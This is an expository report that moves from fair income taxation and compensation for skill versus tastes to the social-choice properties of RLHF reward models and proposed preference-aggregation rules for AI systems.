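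What counts as a fair society depends on γ, the degree to which people are compensated for differences in skill. If γ is 0, the market outcome without redistribution is fair. If γ is 1, everyone should be as well off as they would be in a market where all had the same wage.

In a society that contains only Eli and Nina and has no taxes, each has a money-metric utility of 0. With γ = 1, the common wage is $13.42. At that wage, Eli's utility would be 540 instead of 300, and Nina's would be 60 instead of 300. A fair society would therefore take $240 a week from Nina and give it to Eli, leaving him with $840 for 60 hours of work and her with $360 for 20. Without taxes, his fairness gap is −240 and hers is 240. With γ = ½, the gaps shrink to −138 and 138, and with γ = 0 they disappear. Eli's claim is large partly because a higher wage is worth more to someone who works long hours. An income tax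 can't close any of these gaps, because Eli and Nina have the same income.

Ooghe and colleagues applied their measure to 861 single people without children in Belgium, using survey data on incomes in 2016. They calculated or estimated each person's hourly wage and inferred tastes for work from their choice among 0, 24, 38 and 51 hours a week. They then simulated four reforms, each giving an extra €75 a month to one group: the unemployed, or the poorest, middle or richest third of workers.

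The table shows how much efficiency each reform gains or loses for every euro of revenue it costs, under two assumptions about jobs. Under the first, everyone can choose any of the four options, so anyone without a job prefers not to work. Under the second, some people can't get the hours they want.

| Group that gets €75 a month | Everyone can choose their hours | Some people can't get the hours they want |
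|---|---|---|
| Unemployed | −0.67 | −0.53 |
| Poorest third of workers | 0.09 | −0.04 |
| Middle third of workers | 0.87 | 0.14 |
| Richest third of workers | 0.90 | 0.34 |

Paying the unemployed more is inefficient because some workers give up their jobs. But social welfare also depends on unfair inequality, and changes in unfair inequality affect the results more than changes in efficiency do.

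If everyone can choose their hours, giving the money to the richest third raises welfare the most when γ is below about 0.7. Above that, the best reform helps the middle or the poorest third, and helping the unemployed is never best. If some people can't find work, the richest third still come first when γ is close to 0. But the unemployed come first once γ is above about 0.5 and society cares enough about unfairness to accept losing about 30% of the money in a transfer between two people whose gaps differ by €500.

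The unemployed move from last place to first if jobs are assumed to be scarce rather than always available. If jobs are always available, not working shows a strong taste for leisure, and nobody owes the unemployed anything for that. If jobs are scarce, many of them are far worse off than they would be in a fair society. Data on hours can't show which assumption is true. Ooghe and colleagues separate tastes from opportunities by assuming that tastes vary with age and gender but not with education, region or nationality, and they present this only as an illustration.

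So people who fully agree about fairness can still disagree about the tax. With full compensation for skill and very strong priority for the worst treated, the model's tax favours the working poor if jobs are plentiful, as Fleurbaey and Maniquet's theory does, and the unemployed if jobs are not plentiful.

### What do people want to compensate?

In December 2012, Saez and Stantcheva asked about 1,100 Americans on an online work platform which of two people was more deserving of a $1,000 tax break. Their sample wasn't designed to represent the country, but two of the questions directly concern tastes.

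In the first, each person earns $50,000 and pays $10,000 in tax. One loves expensive restaurants and travel and always feels short of money, and the other is frugal and content. About 74% of respondents considered them equally deserving, 21.5% chose the frugal person, and only about 4% chose the spender. Few respondents, then, wanted to compensate expensive tastes. A utilitarian who believed the spender gets more from an extra dollar would have to choose her.

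The second question described two people like Eli and Nina. Both earn $30,000 a year, one by working 60 hours a week at $10 an hour and the other by working 20 hours at $30. About 54% of respondents considered them equally deserving, 43% chose the one who works long hours, and 3% chose the one who works part-time. This is some support for compensating low wages, but some respondents may have wanted to reward effort rather than make up for low skill, because the two people also differ in hours and the survey called the first "very hard-working". A cleaner test would vary wages and hours separately.

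Ooghe and colleagues cite earlier surveys of this research and report that most people accept earnings differences that come from a taste for work but disagree about those that come from skill. This fits their choice to leave γ open but never treat a taste for leisure as a disadvantage.

Other answers are harder to turn into a tax policy. Most respondents in Saez and Stantcheva's survey thought that a family earning $50,000 and paying $15,000 in tax deserved a tax break more than one earning $40,000 and paying $5,000, although both are left with $35,000. If this means that weights should rise with taxes paid, we get the kind of weights that led to Ann and Ben's cycle. But the respondents may have assumed that the first family worked harder, although the question didn't mention effort.

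### Tastes for goods, and welfare functions chosen for convenience

Purchases can sometimes reveal differences between people that their incomes don't. If people like Nina spend more on golf than people like Eli, a tax on golf moves money between them even though their incomes are the same. In 1976, Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz described conditions under which a government with a good income tax should tax all goods alike. In *Optimal Policy with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Kaplow asks whether this result holds when tastes differ. In *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design*, Doligalski, Dworczak and colleagues (2025) generalise the Atkinson-Stiglitz result to people who differ in both earning ability and tastes for goods. They find conditions on tastes under which the government should leave goods markets alone and redistribute only through the income tax.

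Economists still often take the welfare weights as given and study how the best policy depends on them, without explaining how the weights should be chosen. *Topping Up and Optimal Redistribution* (2026) shows that raising the weights, or spreading them further apart around the same average, never reduces the optimal amount of redistribution. If the average weight rises above the cost of public funds, the government should start to offer a free public option.

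Manski (2025), in *What is the General Welfare?*, criticises economists for choosing welfare functions partly because they are easy to work with. He has done this himself and sees some use in it, but worries that the results have little to do with people's actual, varied preferences. He also suspects that economists sometimes choose a function because it supports a policy they already favour. One of his examples is Mirrlees's assumption that everyone has the same preferences between consumption and leisure.

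Lockwood and Weinzierl derive their results from simple utility functions and weights. These simplifications do little harm, since a higher β still lowered tax rates in their simulations with more general functions and weights. Ignoring tastes altogether is more serious because it can change who should get the money, as the Belgian results show.

Manski wants welfare functions to include more of what people care about, such as how income is distributed, how they and others behave, and how society combines preferences. The survey respondents who favoured the person working 60 hours had preferences about distribution and behaviour. Preferences about how to combine preferences are harder to include. If Eli thinks low wages deserve extra weight and Nina thinks they don't, an economist who wants to respect both views still needs a rule for combining them.

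## 2017 to 2026: how AI training on pooled human judgements weighs different tastes

Companies that train AI chatbots also have to combine conflicting judgements from many people, and they usually do so without choosing a rule for combining them. They show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train the chatbot on the choices. Paul Christiano and colleagues published an influential version of this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in 2017. Even when people disagree because they want different things, the training produces a single ranking of answers, and so gives some weight to each person's tastes.

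### From choices to scores

Developers first fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score, r. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry formula, under which the chance that someone chooses answer A over answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. It rises to 73% if A's score is higher by 1, to 88% if it is higher by 2, and to 99.8% if it is higher by 6.

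A computer adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the sum of −log P(chosen over rejected) over all comparisons. If people chose A over B 73 times out of 100, A's score ends up about 1 higher than B's. Real reward models are neural networks, so they also score answers nobody has compared. The developers then train the chatbot to give higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

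The formula depends only on gaps between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. The scores' unit depends on how consistently people choose. If they paid closer attention and chose A 88% of the time instead of 73%, the gap would double, even though they might not like A any more than before.

This method treats everyone as having the same scores. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, points out that the method therefore treats disagreement as noise around a shared judgement. That is reasonable if people are checking a sum, but not if some want a short answer and others want a long one.

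### A majority with a mild preference

In an example made up for this report, 60% of people prefer answer A by a gap of 2, and 40% prefer B by a gap of 6. Each person chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, using their own gap.

| Group | Share of people | Gap | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer A | 60% | 2 in favour of A | 88.1% |
| Prefer B | 40% | 6 in favour of B | 0.2% |
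| Everyone | 100% | 1.2 in favour of B, on average | 52.9% |

The average gap is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 6 = −1.2, which favours B. But A wins about 53% of the pooled comparisons, so the reward model scores A 0.12 higher.

How strongly B's supporters prefer B has little effect because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens out. With a gap of 2, they would choose B 88% of the time, and a larger gap can add at most 12 percentage points. Even if their gap were a million, A would still win 52.8% of the comparisons.

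The second stage of training can turn this narrow win into a large one. In the ideal case, it multiplies the chance of each answer by e^(k·r), where r is the answer's score and k measures how strongly the developers push for high scores, then rescales the chances to add up to 100%. If the chatbot originally gave A and B equally often and k is 20, it gives A 91% of the time after this stage.

### Strong preferences or steady answers?

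A gap of 6 means only that B's supporters almost never choose A. They may care a lot about the difference, or they may care as little as A's supporters and answer more carefully. The gap alone therefore doesn't show that the reward model has picked the wrong answer.

Let a person's gap be β × d, where d is the difference in utility between the two answers and β is the person's consistency. If everyone has a β of 1, B's supporters care three times as much as A's, and B has the higher average utility. If B's supporters instead have a β of 3, both groups have a d of 2, and A has the higher average utility by 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4. Both cases produce the same choices, so the data fit several scales that favour different people, as when Dana and Terrence measured consumption in different units.

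Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, show that the problem arises even for one person. Nearly everyone would choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and accurate medical advice over dangerous advice. The Bradley–Terry formula therefore gives both improvements about the same gap in score, although the medical one matters far more.

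A defender of pooled training could say that it is right to give large gaps in utility so little weight, since we don't know what they mean. Once people answer fairly consistently, each counts about equally. This is sensible when nobody can compare people's utilities, but it is a decision about fairness, and it means that a small group with a great deal at stake will usually lose.

### The voting rule behind the scores

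Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's data, including who made each choice. They proved that when there are more than two answers, a reward model trained on pooled choices ranks them by their Borda count, the average chance that an answer wins when compared with the others. This holds with unlimited data and a separate score for each answer.

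The Borda count is a voting rule named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. According to Halpern and colleagues, the equation behind the result goes back to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournaments, and Siththaranjan and colleagues restated it for AI training.

Roberto-Rafael Maura-Rivero and colleagues give an example in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025). Two people rank red first, green second and blue last. Three rank blue first, red second and green last. If each person compares every pair once, red wins seven comparisons, blue six and green two. The reward model therefore scores red highest, although three of the five people like blue best.

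They find this counterintuitive, but there is also a good case for red, because nobody ranks it last and two people rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable answers, and report the criticism that this can reward blandness.

The effect of green is harder to defend. Without green, blue beats red by three to two. Suppose we replace green with a slightly duller red, which everyone ranks just below the original red. The two red supporters still rank blue last, so the counts are again seven, six and two, and red wins only because someone added a near-copy of it. Chatbots can produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so their developers may often have this problem.

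The blue supporters can also gain by lying. If all three claim to prefer green to red, blue wins six comparisons, green five and red four.

### Whose utilities does the Borda count add up?

If people always choose what they prefer, the Borda count replaces each person's utility for an answer with the share of answers that the person likes less, and averages these shares. The result depends only on people's preference orderings, so the Borda count needs less information than relative utilitarianism. But the shares, like relative utilitarian scores, depend on which other answers are included.

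Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the harm this can do with a company that trains an assistant for students applying to college. The company asks its users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students with low incomes. In their example, 80% of the users have high incomes and find the information slightly annoying, so they lose 1 unit of utility each, while the other 20% gain 20 units each. Showing the information would raise average utility by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units, but users reject it in 80% of comparisons, so the assistant learns to leave it out.

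Pooled training does rank answers by average utility under some conditions, such as when each person's utility for an answer is the average plus an independent random amount, drawn from the same ordinary distribution for every answer. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet this condition because a few people value the grant far more than everyone else does. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

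### When the reward model doesn't follow Borda

Developers sometimes replace split votes with the majority's choice before they fit the reward model. Halpern and colleagues explain that the scores then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks each answer by how many others it beats by majority. Blue beats both red and green by three to two, so it now ranks first. A step that looks like data cleaning therefore changes which colour the same five people get. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) also reports a result by Xiao and colleagues that training follows majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison.

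When majority preferences form a cycle, no set of scores can agree with all of them. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) uses such cycles to separate the preferences that a reward model can represent from those it can't.

More surprisingly, a reward model can violate the Pareto principle by going against a unanimous preference. The Borda count never ranks an answer below one that everyone likes less, but this guarantee applies only if the reward model can give each answer any score. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), Luise Ge and colleagues proved that the guarantee can fail when the model must score an answer by adding up its weighted features.

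Another of this report's own examples shows how. Everyone likes clarity a little, but 60% of people love detail (utility = 2 × detail + clarity) and 40% hate it (utility = −2 × detail + clarity). The reward model can use only two weights, one for detail and one for clarity.

| Answer | Detail | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| W | 0 | 1 |
| X | 1 | 0 |
| Y | 10 | 1 |
| Z | 0 | 0.99 |

People split 60–40 in favour of the more detailed answer in every pairing of W, X and Y. To fit these choices, X's score must be well above W's and not far below Y's. Detail alone would put X much too close to W. But X is also the least clear, so a negative weight on clarity raises X's score. The best fit gives detail a weight of about 0.05 and clarity about −0.25. The model then scores Z above W, although everyone prefers W to Z.

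Large neural networks can learn many more features than this, but Halpern and colleagues report that later work by Hollender and Kraiczy found the same failure in richer classes of reward models. This failure shows that a method can be based on people's preferences throughout and still violate the Pareto principle.

### How much average utility can training lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how far a method can fall short of the best average utility. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that people choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, each with their own utilities but all with the same consistency, β. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest possible average utility to the average that the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, people could have been twice as well off on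 average.

Our first example fits these assumptions if β is 6. Let A's supporters get a utility of ⅓ from A and 0 from B, and let B's supporters get 1 from B and 0 from A. The average utility is 0.2 for A and 0.4 for B, so choosing A gives a ratio of 2.

When each person makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below (β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β). Gölz and colleagues prove that ordinary reward-model training without the penalty for changing the chatbot has a distortion of at most the square of this number. For large β, the distortion of this training can be at least about β. The table gives the bounds for three values of β.

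| β | Chance of choosing an answer with utility 1 over one with utility 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for reward-model training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | Over 99.99% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The bounds get worse as β rises and people choose more consistently. If β is small, the Bradley–Terry curve is nearly straight over the possible gaps in utility between two answers, so someone with twice the gap moves the pooled percentages about twice as much. If β is large, people choose the answer they prefer almost every time, so their choices show little more than how they rank the answers.

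Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose β is 5, and about 20% of people have a utility of 1 for one special answer and 0 for every other answer. The other 80% have a utility of 0 for the special answer and 0.1 for every other answer. The large group has only a mild preference, so it chooses the other answers over the special one 62% of the time, while the small group chooses the special one 99% of the time. Together they split 50–50 on every pair, so no method can identify the special answer, although its average utility is 0.2 and that of the others is 0.08.

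The penalty for changing the chatbot can make matters much worse. Gölz and colleagues describe a case with three answers, a, b and c, to which we can add numbers. Suppose β is 10 and nearly everyone has a utility of 0.1 for a, 0 for b and 1 for c, but one person in 5,000 has a utility of 1 for b and 0 for the others. Almost all comparisons involve c, which usually wins. Because of its few supporters, b beats c slightly more often than a does, so b gets a higher score than a. If the original chatbot almost never gives c and the penalty prevents it from changing much, the trained chatbot can only give a or b. It gives b, whose average utility is 0.0002, instead of a, whose average utility is 0.1.

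In such cases the distortion grows exponentially with β, and it has no limit if developers choose the pairs for comparison in certain ways. But the example depends on people mostly judging an answer that the chatbot hardly ever gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can be when the comparisons match the chatbot's own answers. They also show that Nash learning, one of the proposed replacements for reward models, achieves the lowest possible distortion with or without the penalty.

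These results depend on the shared β. If B's supporters in our first example are only more careful than A's, training has chosen the answer with the higher average utility and there is no loss. Limiting everyone's utilities to the range from 0 to 1 doesn't settle this, since people may use very different parts of that range.

### Measurements on real judgements

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested pooling on a public set of comparisons that Anthropic collected to train chatbots. People judged which answer was more helpful in half the comparisons and which was less harmful in the other half. The researchers estimated how much of the variation in utility came from the answers and how much from hidden context. The answers explained 89% of the variation in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were pooled.

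They then used prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained on the helpfulness data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52% of these prompts, compared with 4% for a model trained on the harmlessness data and 25% for one trained on the pooled data. Pooling therefore changed which answers scored higher, but the conflict here came from two sets of instructions, not from people with different tastes.

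Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They simulated one comparison per person from the ratings, trained on the comparisons, and measured the loss on the ratings of other people in the sample, both for the whole population and for groups defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. In the group that did worst relative to its own best mix of coffees, Nash learning on the pooled comparisons had an average distortion of 1.28, while serving the four coffees equally often had a distortion of only 1.12. Pooled training raised average utility in the whole population but lowered it in several groups.

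These losses are far smaller than the worst cases above, even though the theory set no limit on the loss, because the simulated people always chose the coffee they had rated higher. But Brodkey and colleagues didn't test an ordinary reward model, and coffee may divide people less than politics or religion. They also treated the rescaled ratings as utilities, which assumes that two people who give a coffee the same rating like it equally.

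Whitfill and Slocum tried to measure strength of preference directly by asking five people how much they would pay to replace one chatbot answer with another. They collected over 25,000 judgements. A model trained on these amounts had a 56% lower squared error when predicting new ones than a model trained only on which answer people preferred. This is good evidence that people can report something that their choices leave out, though we would expect a model trained on payments to predict payments better.

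The amounts don't show who cares more, because the five people stated them but never paid them, and a rich person might offer more for the same improvement. Whitfill and Slocum propose dividing each person's amounts by their standard deviation, as in the variance method for comparing utilities. They say they are trying to find the chatbot that its developer would like best, not to aggregate different people's preferences.

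### Asking each person more than once

Halpern and colleagues report that even slightly richer data could help distinguish indifference from disagreement. If everyone compares A and B once and the result is 50–50, everyone may be indifferent, or half may strongly prefer A and half B. If each person is asked twice and answers independently each time, indifferent people will contradict themselves half the time, while people with strong preferences rarely will. Under further assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to find out how many people have each kind of preference. The time people take to answer may also indicate how much they care.

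Repeated questions still measure the strength of a preference by how consistently a person answers. Someone who has no preference and someone who isn't paying attention will both keep changing their answers.

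## 2024 to 2026: rules proposed for aggregating human preferences in AI systems

Many newer proposals first estimate what each person or group wants, instead of pooling everyone's choices from the start. Developers must then choose a rule for combining the estimates. With the method in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), for example, developers fit a separate reward function for each party and then pick a welfare function from the u^(1−γ)/(1−γ) family, which ranges from the plain sum to maximin. The paper describes giving every party equal weight as a normative choice.

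### Adding up fitted utilities

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, work out the utilitarian version in detail. They start with each person's choices between pairs of options and describe each option by its features, such as how long a kidney patient has waited. They assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of these features, estimate each person's weights with the Bradley–Terry formula, and add up everyone's utilities.

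Suppose an AI system chooses which of two patients gets a kidney, and only two features matter: the extra years of life from the transplant and the years spent waiting. Ann gives a unit of extra life a weight of 3 and a unit of waiting a weight of 1. Ben's weights are 1 and 2. The system faces three kinds of decision equally often:

1. Patient A would gain one more unit of life than patient B, and both have waited equally long.
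2. Patient A has waited one unit longer, and both would gain equally.
3. Patient A would gain one more unit of life, but patient B has waited one unit longer.

Ann and Ben both want A to get the kidney in the first two cases. In the third, Ann prefers A by 3 − 1 = 2, and Ben prefers B by 2 − 1 = 1.

Wojtowicz and colleagues measure welfare relative to a system that chooses between A and B by coin toss. For each decision, they subtract one half from the chance that the system picks A, then multiply the result by how much more utility a person gets from A than from B. The table shows the sum over the three decisions, assuming that A gets the kidney in the first two.

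| Third decision | Ann | Ben | Sum | Ben, weights tripled | Sum with Ben's weights tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Coin toss | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| Always B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 7 |

To find the best system, Wojtowicz and colleagues use what they call a system's impact, which is how much more of each feature the chosen patients have than they would under coin tosses. Always choosing A in the third decision has an impact of (1, 0), meaning one unit of extra life and none of waiting, while always choosing B has an impact of (0, 1). To get a person's welfare, we multiply each number in the impact by that person's weight for the feature and add the results, so Ann gets 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3 from always choosing A.

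Their main theorem shows that the possible impacts form a convex set with flat sides, so finding the highest sum is a linear problem, which computers solve easily. Every impact inside the set comes from exactly one setting of the model's parameters, leaving aside features that make no difference to the decisions. A model can come as close as we like to the impacts on the edge. For instance, a model that gives life and waiting the same very large weight almost always picks A in the first two decisions and is equally likely to pick either option in the third. A designer can therefore start from the consequences she wants and work back to a model.

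The theorem doesn't determine which consequences she should want. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite Harsanyi to justify a weighted sum, as does *The Sign Estimator* (2025), which also aims to maximise users' total utility. But Harsanyi's theorem doesn't fix each person's scale, and Ben's fitted weights might triple to 3 and 6 just because he answers more carefully. *The Sign Estimator* notes that with linear utilities, multiplying all the combined weights by the same number doesn't change which models are optimal, because developers decide separately how hard to push for high scores. But tripling only Ben's weights changes Ann's and Ben's combined weights from 4 for life and 3 for waiting to 6 and 7, so patient B gets the kidney in the third case.

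### Kidneys, food, chatbots and trolleys

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested several rules on existing data about four kinds of decision. They compared maximizing the sum with random dictatorship, in which the system picks a person at random, with equal chances, and decides as that person would. Nobody can gain by lying under random dictatorship, whereas Ben could get his way by exaggerating if the system maximized the sum.

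| Decisions | New choices that the linear utilities predicted correctly | Share of the highest sum that random dictatorship lost |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients | 87.8% | 15.7% |
| Chatbot answers | 74.5% | 26.0% |
| Food donations | 79.5% | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 60.1% | 41.8% |

The linear utilities fit the kidney data well. Some respondents saw the same question more than once and contradicted themselves 6.9% of the time, so no model of a person could get more than 93.1% of these repeated choices right. The linear model got 89.9% right. Adding squared features helped a little, but treating the utilities as linear when they were quadratic reduced welfare by only about 1%.

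The trolley results are much weaker. The model's predicted probabilities had an average log loss of 1.005, worse than the 0.69 from assigning 50% to every choice, because the model was often confident and wrong. The sum gives more influence to people whose fitted preferences look more definite, so we shouldn't put much trust in the 41.8%.

Random dictatorship lost less where majorities were larger. In theory it can lose almost everything if a few people care intensely about something and nearly everyone else mildly prefers the opposite, as with the Pell Grant. Wojtowicz and colleagues didn't find this pattern in their data. In the kidney and food data, most people agreed on whether a feature should count for or against someone but disagreed about how much.

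Pooled training, random dictatorship and maximising the sum each left some of the 2,387 people in the chatbot data worse off than coin tosses would have. A designer can prevent this by maximising the sum subject to a floor on everyone's welfare. In the kidney example, a floor of 1.5 for each person requires a coin toss in the third decision. Doubling Ben's weight in the sum would justify the same coin toss, because his gap of 1 would then balance Ann's gap of 2. In the chatbot data, floors protected the worst-off people but lowered average welfare, and a small number of people accounted for most of that reduction.

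For kidneys, though, "welfare" only measures how much the respondents liked the decisions. They were choosing between other people, so a respondent is badly off in this sense if the system keeps giving kidneys to patients he wouldn't have picked. A floor on welfare protects respondents with unusual opinions but does nothing for patients who die waiting. The measure makes more sense for chatbot answers, which people may want for themselves.

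### Voting rules for answers

Other researchers ask which axioms a method satisfies. In 2024, Luise Ge and colleagues showed that a reward model can go against a unanimous preference. According to Halpern and colleagues, the proof covers not only the Bradley–Terry formula but a large family of training objectives with convex penalties, so developers can't solve the problem by switching to another objective in that family. Adding up separately fitted utilities avoids the problem, provided the fits are right, because an option that gives everyone higher utility also has a higher sum.

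Nash learning drops the reward model. Its input is the percentage of people who prefer each answer to each other answer, and it looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats in majority comparisons. If one answer beats all the others, the chatbot always gives that one. If three equal groups rank three answers a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b, a majority prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a, so the chatbot gives each answer a third of the time. How strongly people prefer an answer matters only through its effect on the percentages. Exact copies of an answer don't affect the result, but Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies can.

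Ariel Procaccia and colleagues proposed a repair for the problem near-copies cause in reward models. They weight each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other candidate, so answers that are crowded together split the weight of their area. This works only if people are nearly evenly split between answers that are nearly the same. It fails in the earlier example with five people, where everybody preferred red to a slightly duller red. If the two reds get a quarter of the weight each and blue gets half, red still beats blue, by 0.575 to 0.55, although three of the five people like blue best. Someone also has to decide how to measure the distance between two answers.

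### Helping the worst-off group

In 2024 Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF, which trains a model to make the least satisfied group of evaluators as satisfied as possible. *APPA* (2026) describes a similar but less strict method, in which developers track how well the model has served each group during training and give more weight to the groups it has served badly.

Both need a way to tell which group is worst off. In the kidney example, maximin gives A the kidney in a third of the disputed cases, which leaves Ann and Ben with 1.67 each. If we triple Ben's weights, maximin always picks A, because that gives them 3 each. So Ben wins the disputed decision under the sum when his weights are larger, but loses it under maximin, as happened when Dana and Terrence changed the units of consumption.

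Maximin can also let somebody who hardly cares decide the outcome. If we divide Ben's original weights by ten in the third case, his welfare is between 0.1 and 0.2 whatever happens, and Ann's is never below 1. Ben always counts as worst off, so maximin always picks B. The same would happen if he cared a great deal but answered carelessly.

In *APPA*, every group's scores lie between 0 and 1, so no group can have enormous scores. But if one group scores all ordinary answers between 0.7 and 0.9 and another uses the whole range, the first will rarely look badly served, even when it gets the ordinary answers it likes least.

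In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) used a simulation to test how much scales matter. An AI system could inspect one of five warehouses at a time, and each of five simulated people cared about a different one. The researchers gave each person a random scale for the harm from an accident and measured inequality with the Gini index, where 0 means that everyone does equally well. Maximizing the sum gave an index of 0.44 and leximin gave 0.29, while two rules that ignore scales gave about 0.02.

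This shows that leximin doesn't guarantee equal results when scales differ. But Alamdari and colleagues rescaled everybody's results to run from 0 to 1 before measuring inequality, which assumes that the differences in scale were meaningless. If one person really stood to lose ten times as much from an accident as another, the sum correctly gave that person's loss more weight, and the test would count this as unfairness.

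### Equal shares of influence

One of the two rules that did well in the simulation scores a policy for each person by the share of all possible policies that the person likes less. It then chooses the policy whose lowest score across people is highest. The rule uses only people's rankings of policies. Alamdari and colleagues prove that there is always a policy that everyone likes at least as much as about 37% of the alternatives, and that no higher percentage can be guaranteed.

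In the kidney example, this rule picks A in 58% of the disputed cases, and tripling Ben's weights doesn't change that. But if the system handled only the disputed kind of decision, the rule would pick A half the time. The two kinds of decision that Ann and Ben agree about affect the result for the disputed kind, much as new restaurants affected the result under relative utilitarianism.

This is fairly close to Fleurbaey and Maniquet's equal-fraction ranking, which also measures each person's position as a share of a fixed whole, although the whole here consists of possible policies instead of goods. Alamdari and colleagues also study a rule that shares out vetoes, so that any 30% of the people can rule out 30% of the policies. If the disputed decision is the only one to settle, Ann can rule out the half of the policies she likes least and Ben can rule out the other half, which leaves a coin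 toss.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a chatbot give each answer at least roughly in proportion to the share of people who like it best. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% another, a chatbot trained with Nash learning, or with a reward model and no penalty for departing from its original behavior, gives the first answer every time. The proposed rule also limits how much a group can increase its share of the answers by lying about its preferences.

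Kim and colleagues' method doesn't require knowing who made which choice, but pairwise percentages don't fully reveal what share of people has each answer as their favourite. If half the people rank three answers a-b-c and half c-b-a, every pair splits 50–50 and a is the favourite of half the people. Every pair also splits 50–50 if half rank them b-a-c and half c-a-b, but then a is nobody's favourite. Kim and colleagues therefore work out the range of shares that fit the data. For example, an answer that loses 70% of its comparisons with some rival can't be the favourite of more than 30% of people. They then choose a mix that suits the range.

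They report successful tests on recommendations and language models. But the guarantee covers only first choices, so it can't favour a compromise that everyone ranks second. The guarantee also seems wrong for some questions. If 5% of people like a dangerous answer best, a chatbot that follows the rule must sometimes give it.

Ordinary pooled training already distributes influence in a similar way. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that its expected effect on welfare is the same as if the system answered each question by picking a random labeller and copying their choice. The result assumes that the training questions resemble those the system later answers, and that the developers don't push the model further towards high scores. Someone who labels ten times as many comparisons as Ann therefore has ten times her influence, even if nobody intended this.

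Equal influence is the closest any of these proposals comes to resourcism. None of them gives people equal budgets or measures how well off they are by their share of goods. Giving everyone an equal chance to decide also counts a trivial preference as much as a vital one, whereas a person with a fair budget can spend more of it on what matters most to her.

### Separate models for separate people

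If Ann wants short answers and Ben wants long ones, a chatbot can give each of them what they like. Halpern and colleagues describe several ways to do this. Developers can sort people into groups and fit a reward model for each group, though members of the same group may still disagree. They can also describe each user by a few numbers, estimated from a handful of the user's choices, and use those numbers to adjust a shared model. Another method, by Halpern and others, fits a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the whole population's, including how it splits, such as 60–40.

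Personalisation avoids the aggregation problem only where one person's answer doesn't affect anyone else. Ann and Ben can't each have their own rule for who gets the same kidney. Even a private answer can affect others, such as by helping Ben write fake reviews of Ann's restaurant. Halpern and colleagues also report worries that personalised chatbots may narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe.

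Offering a shortlist is a compromise between giving everyone the same answer and building a separate model for each person. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) studies an algorithm that offers everyone the same few options and lets each person choose. In the model, people sometimes fail to recognise what they would like best, so a shorter list can help them even if the algorithm doesn't share their tastes.

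Suppose there are three films, each the favourite of a third of the users, and only a favourite is worth watching. On their own, people find their favourite half the time. If an algorithm gives them a list of two films that includes it, they find it 90% of the time. If the algorithm always lists the same two films, two groups succeed 90% of the time and the third never does. If it picks two at random, everyone succeeds 60% of the time. The average is the same, but only the random list makes every group better off than without the algorithm. Song and colleagues prove more generally that an algorithm without randomness can always achieve the highest total utility, but that sometimes only a random one can benefit everybody. These results come from theory and simulations, not from tests with real users.

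### Norms instead of preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should be aligned with norms suited to its role, such as that of a general assistant, rather than with preferences. They think the people it affects should agree on these norms even though their values differ. Like Rawls's primary goods, this approach wouldn't require a common scale for how well people's lives go.

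This has some clear advantages over adding up utilities. An assistant could refuse to help with a fraud without anyone working out whether the fraudster wants the money more than the victim does. In the kidney data, one feature was how many hours a week a patient worked. Ann and Ben might agree that this shouldn't count at all, whatever weight people gave it in the survey.

Halpern and colleagues argue that written principles still leave an aggregation problem. Some developers already train chatbots to follow a "constitution", but somebody has to combine people's views about what goes into it and decide what to do when its principles conflict.

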